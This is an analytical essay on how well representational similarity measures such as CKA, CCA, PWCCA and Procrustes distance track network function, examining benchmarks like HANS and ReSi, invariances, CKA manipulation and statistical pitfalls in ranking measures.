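Suppose two image classifiers are each right on 900 of 1,000 images. If they make the same mistakes on the same 100 images, their predictions are identical. If they fail on different images, they disagree on 200. The gap in accuracy is zero either way. For error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$, the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree lies within these limits:

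$$|e_A - e_B| \;\le\; \text{disagreement} \;\le\; e_A + e_B$$

The accuracy gap between two networks is the lower limit on how much their behavior differs. Any gap therefore proves that they behave differently, but networks with equal accuracy can still differ in behavior.

The inequality gives another reason to use the best network as the reference. If the reference made no errors, the two limits would coincide and the accuracy gap would equal the disagreement. Real references make many errors. The best network on HANS was right on nearly 60% of the sentences, so a network that was right on 40% might disagree with it on anywhere from about 20% to nearly all of them.

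Trained networks do differ in this way. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* describes two CIFAR-10 classifiers with nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their outputs, which is zero when two networks assign identical probabilities, was about 1.1. The mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. A benchmark based on performance gaps would treat the two networks as equal and give CCA a lower score for rating them as dissimilar.

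Comparing predictions input by input, as Klabunde and colleagues do in one of the ReSi tests, reveals disagreements that cancel out in an average, though only on the inputs tested.

### Does the difference lie in the representation, and does the network use it?

Premise 2 is safest when downstream performance is measured by probing accuracy. If the same kind of probe, trained on the same labels, does better on one representation than on another, the two representations must differ, unless the gap comes from noise in training the probe.

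OOD accuracy is less straightforward because it depends on the whole network. Two networks could have identical activations at layer 3 and still differ in accuracy because of their later layers. The benchmark would then penalize a measure for correctly giving a distance of zero at layer 3. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that when similarity is grounded in predictions, a difference may come from the classifier on top of the representation and not from the representation itself. This may partly explain why the HANS correlations were weaker in the first layers than in the middle ones.

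Probing accuracy has a different weakness, which affects premise 1. A probe may pick up information that the network never uses. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes "nuisance neurons", which have arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Adding one can't change the network's output. But if the new neuron responds differently to indoor and outdoor scenes, a probe for that distinction will become more accurate. Two networks with identical behaviour would then appear to differ in functionality.

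The BERT networks in the 2021 probing tests had learned only general language modelling. The probes showed that their layers contained information about sentiment, but not that the networks relied on it.

Whether this is a problem depends on why someone is comparing the representations. An engineer who plans to train a new classifier on a layer cares about what a probe can extract from it. A researcher who wants to know how the network reaches its own answers needs to intervene, for instance by removing part of a layer and seeing what changes. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues mention one such experiment, in which neurons were deleted from the linear layers of image classifiers. Procrustes distance and CKA tracked the functional changes better than the CCA measures did.

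### The same function with different internals

Take a linear network with two hidden neurons and output $y = h_1 + h_2$. On four inputs, the neurons' activations are

$$h_1 = (1, 1, -1, -1), \qquad h_2 = (1, -1, 1, -1)$$

Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

$$y = 0.1 \cdot (10\,h_1) + h_2 = h_1 + h_2$$

The output is the same on every input, so no accuracy test, in or out of distribution, can show a gap. A linear probe can compensate in the same way. Braun and colleagues note that this also works in networks of ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs zero when its input is negative.

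The similarity measures disagree about this change. The strengths of the two patterns go from equal to 10 and 1, so the formulas given earlier yield

$$d_{\text{CKA}} = 1 - \frac{100 + 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.286, \qquad d_{\text{Proc}} = 2 - \frac{2\,(10 + 1)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.452$$

The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a layer of 100 neurons with equally strong, mutually orthogonal patterns, with only one neuron rescaled.

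| Measure | 1 of 2 neurons rescaled | 1 of 100 neurons rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | 0 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 0 | 0 |
| CKA | 0.286 | 0.802 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 0.452 | 0.455 |

CCA and PWCCA are right here by the functional standard, and the other two are wrong. The BERT layer-depth benchmark gave the opposite result. Evidently, a measure with a good record on trained networks can still respond to a change that has no effect on the output.

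The rescaling does, however, make the output more sensitive to errors in the outgoing weights. Suppose each outgoing weight is off by an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error in the output is $2\sigma^2$ for the original network and $101\sigma^2$ for the rescaled one. If the functionality of interest is robustness to such errors, CKA and Procrustes detect a real difference that CCA misses. Whether two networks "do the same thing" therefore depends on which functionalities we include.

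Braun and colleagues prove a much more general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. Without further constraints, networks that compute the same function can have almost any hidden representation. Networks with the same hidden representation can also compute different functions if their later weights differ.

They also found that they could reshape the activations of a nonlinear network, trained to recognise handwritten digits, without changing its predicted label for any training image. The network had 1,024 hidden neurons, and its reshaped activations for 1,024 of the training images together formed a picture of two elephants.

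Most of this freedom disappears in networks that are robust to noise in their weights. In the linear case, any two such networks that compute the same function have the same representations up to rotation, so the CKA distance between them is zero. Braun and colleagues point to evidence that ordinary training tends to favour solutions of this kind. Their theorems show that networks can compute the same function with different representations, but not how often training produces such networks.

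One of their results may explain why the measures failed on the challenge sets. In a two-layer linear network, the hidden activations on the training inputs provide no information about accuracy on a second dataset. The new inputs may vary in directions that the training inputs did not. The weights for those directions have no effect on the training inputs, so two networks can have identical activations on those inputs and behave differently on the new ones. Whether the measures failed on the ResNets and BERT networks for this reason is unknown.

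### Nearly equal outputs guarantee little

The last layer may leave less room for such differences. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* studies classifiers and language models that score each possible answer by the dot product of two vectors, one for the input and one for the answer. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and neither has unused directions in its last layer, an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other, so CCA would give a distance of zero.

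But the guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. The proof uses two models whose classes form clusters, with the positions of the clusters shuffled in the second model. Lengthening the answer vectors makes both models more confident, until they put almost all their probability on the same answer even though the clusters remain in different places. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

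KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely answers, so it may be small between two networks that are equally sure a photograph shows a cat but differ greatly over whether "dog" or "truck" comes second. Those differences appear in the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that a small distance between logits does limit how dissimilar the representations can be. When one network was trained to imitate another, matching logits also produced more similar representations than matching probabilities, the standard method.

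Accuracy discards even more information than probabilities do. A benchmark for the last layer would therefore have better theoretical support if it scored measures against differences in logits rather than accuracy. No comparable theory exists for earlier layers, where researchers use similarity measures most.

### Changing CKA while accuracy stays the same

Rescaling a neuron is one way to change a measure's output without changing the network's. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found another that works on CKA. They take a set of activations and shift some of the points, all by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, the CKA similarity between the original and shifted versions approaches

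$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

Here $S$ is the smaller of the two groups (shifted and unshifted), $\rho$ is its share of all the points, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions, which can't exceed the number of neurons. If a single ordinary point out of 10,000 moves in a layer of 512 neurons, the limit is at most about 0.002, so CKA indicates almost no similarity even though the other 9,999 points match perfectly. The distant point's dot product with itself is far larger than every other entry in the input-by-input table, so the comparison depends almost entirely on that entry.

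The same shift has little effect on CCA. A weighted sum of neurons has the same values before and after the shift if its weights are orthogonal to the shift's direction, and there are 511 independent sums of this kind. At least 511 of the 512 correlations therefore stay at 1, and the CCA distance can't exceed 1/512, however far the points move.

Davari and colleagues tried the shift on real activations from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, moving a whole class in a direction that kept the classes linearly separable. The CKA similarity between the original and shifted activations fell towards zero, although a single linear classifier could still classify both with over 90% accuracy.

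They also retrained a CIFAR-10 network to produce chosen patterns of CKA similarity between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The network's accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% when all its layers were made similar under CKA, and 85.4% when they were made as different as possible. The network could also be trained to reproduce a drawing of a Christmas tree or a carrot in its similarity map while its accuracy stayed above 85%. In the version with similar layers, part of one class had moved far away from everything else, much as in the theorem, although the training objective didn't specify this.

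Networks with accuracies of 85.9% and 85.4% could disagree on anywhere from 0.5% to 28.7% of images, so the close accuracies don't prove that behaviour stayed the same. The true figure is probably near the low end, because the retraining penalised departures from the original outputs.

These results limit what a benchmark score can support, because the 2021 correlations were measured on networks produced by ordinary training and may not hold for altered networks. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, since the problematic changes may never arise in many applications. They urge caution with models whose training history is unknown, such as downloaded ones, and recommend using several measures together.

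### How high could a perfect measure score?

Even a good measure should score below 1 on any single functionality, as Ding and colleagues expected, but nobody knows how far below. A toy model gives a sense of the range. Suppose networks differ in $k$ independent and equally important traits, each normally distributed, and a perfect measure's squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in all of them. If a functionality depends on only one trait, the correlation between its squared gap and the squared distance is

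$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With four traits the perfect measure scores 0.5, and with 25 it scores 0.2. Rank correlations are somewhat lower. A score of about 0.2, like those on the Antonymy test, might therefore reflect a poor measure or a nearly perfect one. Noise in the accuracies lowers the perfect measure's score further. Researchers could estimate the effect of this noise by splitting the test questions in half and checking how well the gaps from one half predict the gaps from the other.

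In the model, a single benchmark can also favour the wrong measure. A measure that responds only to the trait being tested scores 1, while the perfect measure scores 0.58. Across three functionalities that each depend on a different trait, the narrow measure scores 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33, while the perfect measure scores 0.58 on all three. This supports the advice of Ding and colleagues to look for consistently high correlations across many functionalities, but the functionalities must differ, because ten sentiment tests would again favour the narrow measure. The six language rows in the 2021 results cover five functionalities.

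### Defining similarity by function

Some researchers avoid choosing a geometric measure by defining similarity through performance. One example is transferred discrepancy, the probe-based distance that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020. On a benchmark that used the same probes as its ground truth, it would score perfectly by construction, so the benchmark couldn't test it. It would also assign a distance of zero to two networks with equal accuracy, even if their representations differed.

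Model stitching is a more direct functional test. It connects the first part of one network to the last part of another through a simple stitching layer, usually an affine map, which converts the first network's activations into a form the second can use. Both parts stay frozen. If the stitched network is nearly as accurate as the one that supplied its last part, the two representations count as similar.

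Balogh and Jelasity compared two ways of fitting the stitching layer. Task loss matching, the usual method, trains it to maximise the stitched network's performance on labelled examples. Direct matching ignores the labels and fits the layer so that the translated activations are as close as possible to the second network's own activations on the same inputs.

The first test was whether each method rated a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. Direct matching, CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes always passed. Task loss matching passed for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, and 24% in a small vision Transformer.

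This seems to happen because the stitching layer learns to produce activations that the second network never encounters in normal use but that still lead it to the right label. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise unusual activations at each layer, and in most cases the detectors completely separated the stitched activations from normal ones. Good accuracy after task loss matching is therefore weak evidence that two representations are similar. Poor accuracy is still useful evidence that they aren't, because the method found no workable translation between them.

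Balogh and Jelasity then ran the 2021 deletion and layer-depth tests on direct matching, using both architectures and three image datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest Spearman correlations across the six combinations. For direct matching, the distance is based on the stitched network's accuracy.

| Measure | Component deletion | Layer depth |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
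| CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Procrustes | 0.72 to 0.86 | not significant to 0.99 |

Direct matching is the only measure without a weak result. It has an advantage, though, because its score and the probing accuracy used as the ground truth are both accuracies at classifying images. When Balogh and Jelasity scored it by the distance left over after fitting instead of by accuracy, the layer-depth correlation for ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 0.96 to a value that wasn't significant.

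Stitching results also depend on the inputs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds test images constructed so that the first network represents them in the same way as ordinary ones. The second network may not treat them as equivalent, even if stitching works well on ordinary images. On the constructed images, CKA and stitching sometimes indicated considerably different degrees of similarity.

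## Do the same measures win on other models, tasks and domains?

No measure has performed best across all models, tasks and domains. The widest comparison in this section is ReSi, a benchmark that Klabunde and colleagues published at ICLR 2025. It scores 24 measures on six tests, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets from three domains. Seven of the architectures are image classifiers and three are language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The other four are graph neural networks, which label the nodes of a graph, for example by predicting a paper's subject from its text and citations.

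Across all six tests, CKA ranks first in language, eighth in vision and eleventh on graphs. Procrustes distance ranks in the top half in every domain, consistent with its steady results in 2021. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, ranks first in vision. It finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in both representations, then divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across the two. If five neighbours are shared, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

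### Grounding by prediction and by design

ReSi defines the right answer in two ways. In grounding by prediction, networks that give different predictions should also have different representations. The 2021 benchmarks mostly work like this. In grounding by design, researchers train groups of networks in different ways, and a good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. The layer-matching check by Kornblith and colleagues was an early example, with depth defining the groups.

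| Test | Grounding | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Prediction | Rate networks as less similar when their accuracies are further apart |
| Output difference | Prediction | Rate networks as less similar when their predictions differ more, input by input |
| Label randomisation | Design | Separate networks by the share of random labels in their training data |
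| Shortcuts | Design | Separate networks by how reliably a planted clue gave away the answer during training |
| Augmentation | Design | Separate networks by how heavily their training inputs were altered |
| Layer monotonicity | Design | Rate layers of one network as less similar the further apart they are |

The planted clue in the shortcut test is a coloured dot in an image or an extra token in a sentence. After training, the researchers compare the networks on inputs with random clues.

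The two prediction tests and the layer test all use Spearman's $\rho$. The layer test correlates similarity with the distance between layers. The benchmark measures output difference by both the share of inputs on which two networks disagree and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

The other three tests use the area under the precision–recall curve. Roughly, one ranks all pairs of networks from most to least similar, calculates the share of same-group pairs in the list down to each same-group pair, and averages these shares. A perfect measure ranks all the same-group pairs first and scores 1. Random guessing scores about the overall share of same-group pairs. With five networks per group, that is 30 of 105 pairs (0.29) for three groups and 20 of 45 (0.44) for two.

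### One language model, six tests

The overall ranks hide a lot of variation, even for a single architecture and dataset. These are the scores of five measures for BERT on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, with output difference measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Distance correlation is related to CKA and compares tables of distances between inputs. The last row is the score expected from guessing.

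| Measure | Accuracy | Output | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Distance correlation | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Jaccard | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 |

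PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly but performs close to chance, or worse, on everything else. Jaccard similarity is the best of the five on shortcuts but performs worse than chance on augmentation, as do 17 of the 24 measures.

A test can also vary in difficulty between domains. For ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 17 measures score at least 0.97 on shortcuts, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. For BERT on SST-2, no measure scores above 0.64. Because the overall comparison uses ranks, a measure that comes first with 0.64 gets the same credit as one that does so with 1.00.

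Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measure to suit the task. They suggest neighbour-based measures for graphs, CKA or distance correlation for language models, and Jaccard similarity for vision. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports a more consistent ranking of measures across artificial networks and brains, but it scores them only on how well they recover known structure, such as model families. It also finds that no single measure is complete. Fusing several measures recovers the known structure better, but the individual measures are still needed to explain what makes two representations similar.

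### Correlations with the wrong sign

In the accuracy test for BERT on SST-2, eight of the 24 measures have statistically significant correlations with the accuracy gaps, but six of the eight have the wrong sign, meaning that networks these measures place further apart tend to have closer accuracies. The six are PWCCA, linear regression, GULP, eigenspace overlap, and two measures that match individual neurons by their correlation. The other two have the right sign. They are second-order cosine similarity, with a correlation of 0.30, and a comparison of how evenly the activations spread out, with a correlation of 0.35.

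These six results are not six separate pieces of evidence, because several of the measures are nearly the same. GULP compares the predictions that regularised linear regressions can make from each representation. ReSi sets the regularisation to zero, and its formula for GULP then reduces to

$$d_{\text{GULP}}^2 = p_A + p_B - 2\sum_i \rho_i^2$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the numbers of neurons and the $\rho_i$ are the correlations from CCA. Eigenspace overlap is also a sum of squared correlations of this kind, divided by the number of neurons. The two measures differ mainly in preprocessing, and they score −0.36 and −0.38. PWCCA and linear regression are close relatives.

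The small number of inputs makes it harder for CCA-based measures to distinguish networks. The SST-2 validation set has 872 sentences, and the last layer of BERT has 768 neurons. Two 768-dimensional subspaces of an 872-dimensional space must share at least $768 + 768 - 872 = 664$ dimensions, so at least 664 of the 768 canonical correlations equal 1 for any two full-rank representations, however different the networks are. This is a milder form of the problem that ruled out PWCCA for images in 2021.

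The accuracies are noisy too. For a network that is right 92% of the time, the standard error on 872 sentences is about 0.9 percentage points. If ten networks trained the same way differ by less than that, the order of their accuracy gaps is mostly chance. The 45 pairs also come from only ten networks, with each network appearing in nine pairs, so an ordinary significance test overstates the evidence.

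### All pairs or one reference?

The ReSi accuracy test roughly follows the 2021 method of Ding and colleagues, who compared every network with the best one and, in their OOD tests, used 100 networks and averaged over layers. ReSi instead uses ten networks that differ only in seed, compares all 45 pairs, and looks only at the last hidden layer. It also uses accuracy on familiar data, which varies less between seeds than accuracy on HANS did.

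Using all pairs can reverse the sign of the result, even for a measure that works correctly. Suppose three good networks have identical representations, and seven weak networks are all less accurate by the same amount. Each weak network's representation lies at distance $r$ from the good ones, in a direction at right angles to those of the other weak networks.

| Pairs | Number | Distance | Accuracy gap |
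|---|---|---|---|
| Good and good | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Good and weak | 21 | $r$ | $g$ |
| Weak and weak | 21 | $1.41\,r$ | 0 |

With a good network as the reference, Spearman's $\rho$ between the distances and the accuracy gaps is 1. Over all 45 pairs it is −0.73, because the most distant pairs have no accuracy gap. With five good and five weak networks, $\rho$ over all pairs would be 0. The 2021 paper chose the best network as the reference to avoid this problem.

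A negative score on this test is therefore weak evidence against a measure, and Procrustes distance's score of −0.14 doesn't contradict its 0.551 on HANS. The output test avoids this problem. If the weak networks in the example make their mistakes on different inputs, the most distant pairs also disagree the most, and the correlation over all pairs is 1.

For BERT on SST-2, the output test gives more sensible results, with 13 measures scoring at least 0.33. But PWCCA, GULP and eigenspace overlap still score below zero, so the choice of pairs can't fully explain their results. The small number of sentences may be part of the reason. Their failure here is weak evidence of how they would do with ten thousand inputs.

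### What preprocessing and training hide

Two of the 24 measures are versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in preprocessing. One divides each representation by its norm before rotating it, as in the 2021 work, and the other keeps the original scale.

| Test | Procrustes, normalised | Procrustes, original scale |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on SST-2, random labels | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Graph network on Flickr, output difference | 0.63 | −0.18 |

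The size of the activations apparently helps to tell the groups apart in the first case and makes it harder in the second. A ranking that lists "Procrustes" without naming the preprocessing is therefore incomplete. Klabunde and colleagues point out that normalising assumes that scale carries no meaning, an assumption that tests like theirs could check.

A more general weakness of grounding by design is that researchers decide how to train the networks but can't fully control what the networks learn, as ReSi acknowledges. ReSi dropped the groups of networks whose accuracies didn't separate. In the vision version of the shortcut test, for instance, it kept only the networks whose training clues were right 0%, 75% or 100% of the time. This makes the ground truth more believable, but it also means the scores describe how well a measure detects large differences.

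Even then, a measure can pass just by detecting a change in one simple statistic. One of the crudest measures in ReSi computes how closely each network's activations align with their average direction, then takes the difference between the two networks. It ignores which inputs a network represents similarly, but it scores 0.96 on random labels for BERT, compared with 0.59 for CKA. Training on random labels evidently changes this statistic.

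The assumption about groups may fail as well. In the graph version of the label test, each network gets its own random labels. There is no obvious reason why five networks that memorised different labels should resemble each other more than they resemble a normal network. A measure that correctly rates them as dissimilar would score lower.

### Removing neurons and comparing behaviour

ReSi compares finished networks without intervening on them. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) delete neurons from convolutional networks, in the experiment mentioned earlier. They compare each network's original representation with the damaged one, and check each measure against how much worse the network performs and how much harder it becomes for a linear classifier to extract information from the layer.

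All the tested measures track changes in probe accuracy better than changes in the network's own performance, so a high score on a probing benchmark may overstate how well a measure tracks the information the network uses. Procrustes distance and CKA outperform the CCA measures on average, but by a smaller margin when the outcome is the network's own performance.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared models' behaviour in more detail than accuracy allows. They trained a linear classifier on each of 19 vision models' representations for each of 20 image datasets. They then compared the classifiers' predictions in several ways, such as whether two models fail on the same images or confuse the same classes. Finally, they correlated these behavioural similarities between pairs of models with the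 scores each representational similarity measure gave the same pairs.

| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Two measures are common in neuroscience. Representational similarity analysis compares two input-by-input tables by rank, and linear predictivity measures how well a linear regression predicts one representation from the other. Bo and colleagues think linear predictivity does badly because it is too flexible. A trained network's activations can predict those of an untrained one quite well.

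The behavioural comparisons that Bo and colleagues use as ground truth mostly agree with each other. Their mean correlation is 0.85, against 0.58 among the similarity measures, so the result depends less on which behavioural comparison a researcher picks. But the models include untrained versions of four architectures, which behave very differently from trained ones. Procrustes distance separates trained from untrained models by 3.73 standard deviations on average, and CCA by 0.57. Some of Procrustes and CKA's lead may come from this easy contrast, and Bo and colleagues say they haven't tested finer differences, such as those between random seeds.

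The same study gives a reason to distrust another popular ground truth, the family a model belongs to. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) scores measures by how well they separate model families and finds that those with stricter rules for aligning representations do better, though it acknowledges that the grouping rests on human intuition. In the data of Bo and colleagues, behaviour barely separates convolutional networks from Transformers. The best behavioural comparison separates them by 0.61 standard deviations, compared with 1.61 for a similarity measure that matches individual neurons. A measure can therefore separate architectures well by picking up differences that hardly affect what the models do.

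### Are large models converging on one representation?

The choice of measure can affect the answer to a scientific question. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Part of the evidence was that larger language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

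*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that size alone can raise similarity scores, in two ways. The first concerns width, the number of neurons in a layer. Take two unrelated representations of $n$ inputs, each with $d$ neurons and equally strong directions. Their CKA similarity ought to be 0, but chance correlations between neurons add up, and the usual estimator gives about

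$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With the 1,024 image–caption pairs used in this debate, that is 0.5 for 1,024 neurons and 0.8 for 4,096. Real layers have a few dominant directions, which lowers the figure, but it still rises with width. Measures that count shared neighbours are almost unaffected. If each input has ten neighbours, two unrelated representations share about 1% of them on average (10/1,023), whatever the width.

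The second problem is that deeper networks have more chances than shallow ones of getting a high score by luck. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers to compare.

The proposed correction estimates what luck would produce. It shuffles the inputs of one network, so that captions no longer belong to their images, and recomputes the highest score over all layers. After many shuffles, it takes the score that only 5% of them exceed as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

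$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

If the raw score $s$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2.

The paper applies this to 204 pairs of vision and language models to measure how strongly similarity rises with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
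| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Before calibration, all three measures support convergence. After calibration, the trend largely disappears for the two that compare overall geometry but remains for the one that compares shared neighbours. A version of CKA restricted to short distances also shows no alignment after calibration. More capable models thus seem to place more of the same inputs close together, but not at matching distances. Comparisons between video and language models showed the same pattern.

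This weakens the original claim without refuting it. Two representations with the same overall geometry also have the same neighbours, so the remaining result is a weaker form of the hypothesis. The correlation of 0.45 is also still positive, and the 204 pairs come from far fewer models. The paper presents its result as a lack of calibrated evidence for global convergence.

Existing benchmarks would not have settled this dispute. The results of Bo and colleagues favour Procrustes distance and CKA, while the vision results in ReSi favour a neighbour-based measure, so a researcher could justify either choice and reach a different conclusion with each. ReSi's prediction tests also compare networks of identical width on the same inputs. Width therefore inflates every pair's score by a similar amount and hardly changes the ranking, so a measure can do well on those tests and still mislead when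 networks differ in width.

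## How can choosing a measure by benchmark score go wrong?

A benchmark score describes how a measure performed on particular networks and tasks, but a researcher choosing a measure wants to know how it will perform on others. The highest score can mislead for three reasons. When a benchmark compares many measures, one may score highest by luck. A developer may adjust a measure until it fits the quirks of a widely reused benchmark. Or the benchmark's tasks may happen to suit one measure, so that its score is accurate but applies to a narrower range of tasks than people assume.

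Testing on more networks reduces the effect of luck on the scores, and testing on new networks shows whether a measure was tuned to the original ones. Neither addresses the choice of tasks, because a measure that suits the chosen tasks will keep scoring best on them however many networks are added.

### The best of 24 useless measures

ReSi's accuracy test correlates each of 24 measures with the accuracy gaps between ten networks, which form 45 pairs. How high would the winner score if no measure had anything to do with accuracy? As an illustration, assume that the 24 measures are independent of each other and that the 45 pairs are too. The Spearman correlation of a useless measure then varies around zero with a standard deviation of

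$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{45-1}} \approx 0.151$$

The largest of 24 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the best useless measure can expect a correlation of about 0.29. The chance that at least one of them reaches significance at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71$$

and the chance that at least one does so with the right sign is 46%.

Real results can look much like this. Khandait and Gerken reprint ReSi's accuracy-test scores for seven image classifiers trained on the 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows the best of the original measures for each classifier, with CKA and Procrustes for comparison.

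| Classifier | Best measure | Its score | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CKA | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-34 | Concentricity difference | 0.34 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| ResNet-101 | CKA | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| VGG-11 | Representational similarity analysis | 0.24 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| VGG-19 | PWCCA | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/32 | Eigenspace overlap | 0.47 | −0.26 | 0.07 |
| ViT-L/32 | Rank similarity | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
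| Average | | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Six different measures score highest on at least one of the seven classifiers, and the top scores average 0.29, as in the illustration. No measure does well across all seven. Rank similarity, a neighbour-based measure, has the highest average at 0.11, which is about what the best of 24 useless measures would average over seven tests. Someone who looked only at ResNet-18 would have a reason to pick CKA for image classifiers, but the results for the other six don't support that choice. The measures may still be sound, since accuracy gaps between seeds are partly noise, but this test gives no grounds for preferring one of them.

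Both independence assumptions fail in ReSi, and the two failures have opposite effects. Many of the measures are closely related. If the 24 measures were eight groups of identical measures, the expected best score would fall to 0.21 and the chance of a significant result to 34%. Related measures also score well together, so a single chance result can look like several independent confirmations.

A useless measure is more likely to score well by chance when the pairs being compared share networks. Suppose one of the ten networks is much less accurate than the other nine, which are equally accurate. Nine of the 45 accuracy gaps are then large and the rest are zero. Suppose also that a useless measure picks one network at random and places it far from all the others. One time in ten it picks the inaccurate network, and its distances correlate perfectly with the accuracy gaps. Otherwise the correlation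 is −0.11. Among 24 independent measures like this, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 92%.

A better significance test would shuffle the accuracies among the ten networks, recompute all 24 correlations, and record the highest. After many shuffles, the best measure's actual correlation should exceed nearly all the recorded values if it isn't due to chance. Shuffling preserves the overlap between pairs that share a network and the relationships between measures, so the test doesn't have to assume that either are independent. A cruder correction divides the 5% threshold by 24, which would require a correlation of about 0.45 if the pairs were independent. None of the eight measures that Klabunde and colleagues mark as significant for BERT on SST-2 has a correlation that strong, positive or negative.

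The 2021 result on HANS is much less vulnerable to this problem because Ding and colleagues compared only three measures, on 100 networks fine-tuned independently. The best of three useless measures would score about 0.09, while the actual averages lie between 0.46 and 0.57.

### Which tasks go into the average?

Procrustes distance has the highest average on the 2021 language tests but leads on only one of the six, Antonymy. CKA leads on three and PWCCA on two. Recalculating from the published Spearman scores shows that the average therefore depends on which tasks one includes.

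| Tasks in the average | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |
| All except component deletion and HANS | 0.517 | 0.533 | 0.457 |
| Component deletion and HANS only | 0.706 | 0.607 | 0.719 |
| Four kinds of benchmark, equal weight | 0.611 | 0.570 | 0.588 |

Each measure comes first in at least one row. The ordinary average in effect counts layer depth twice, because it gives each of the two layer-depth tests as much weight as HANS, even though they use the same 120 representations and differ only in the probing task. The last row gives the four kinds of benchmark equal weight instead, which leaves Procrustes first but puts PWCCA ahead of CKA.

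Procrustes has the highest average in 48 of the 63 possible selections of the six tasks, which range from single tasks to all six together. CKA has the highest in 12 and PWCCA in 3. Procrustes wins every selection that combines component deletion or HANS with at least one of the other four tasks. Its lead is therefore fairly robust, but it depends on those two tasks, where CKA does badly. Someone who considers them irrelevant to their own work has a good case for choosing CKA.

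The way scores are combined also matters. Averaging ranks, as ReSi does, gives Procrustes and CKA the same average of 1.83 on the 2021 language tests, because Procrustes nearly always comes second while CKA is mostly first or last. Averaging raw scores hurts CKA more because it counts how far CKA fell behind in its two losses, which ranks ignore.

On the image tests, the winner depends on the choice of correlation coefficient. CKA leads Procrustes by 0.312 to 0.303 in Spearman's $\rho$, but Procrustes leads by 0.230 to 0.217 in Kendall's $\tau$. (These averages use the appendix values for CIFAR-10C. The values in the paper's summary table give the same two winners.) The same reversal occurs on both probing tasks, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. It is sensible to treat the two measures as tied, since nobody has a strong reason to prefer one coefficient here.

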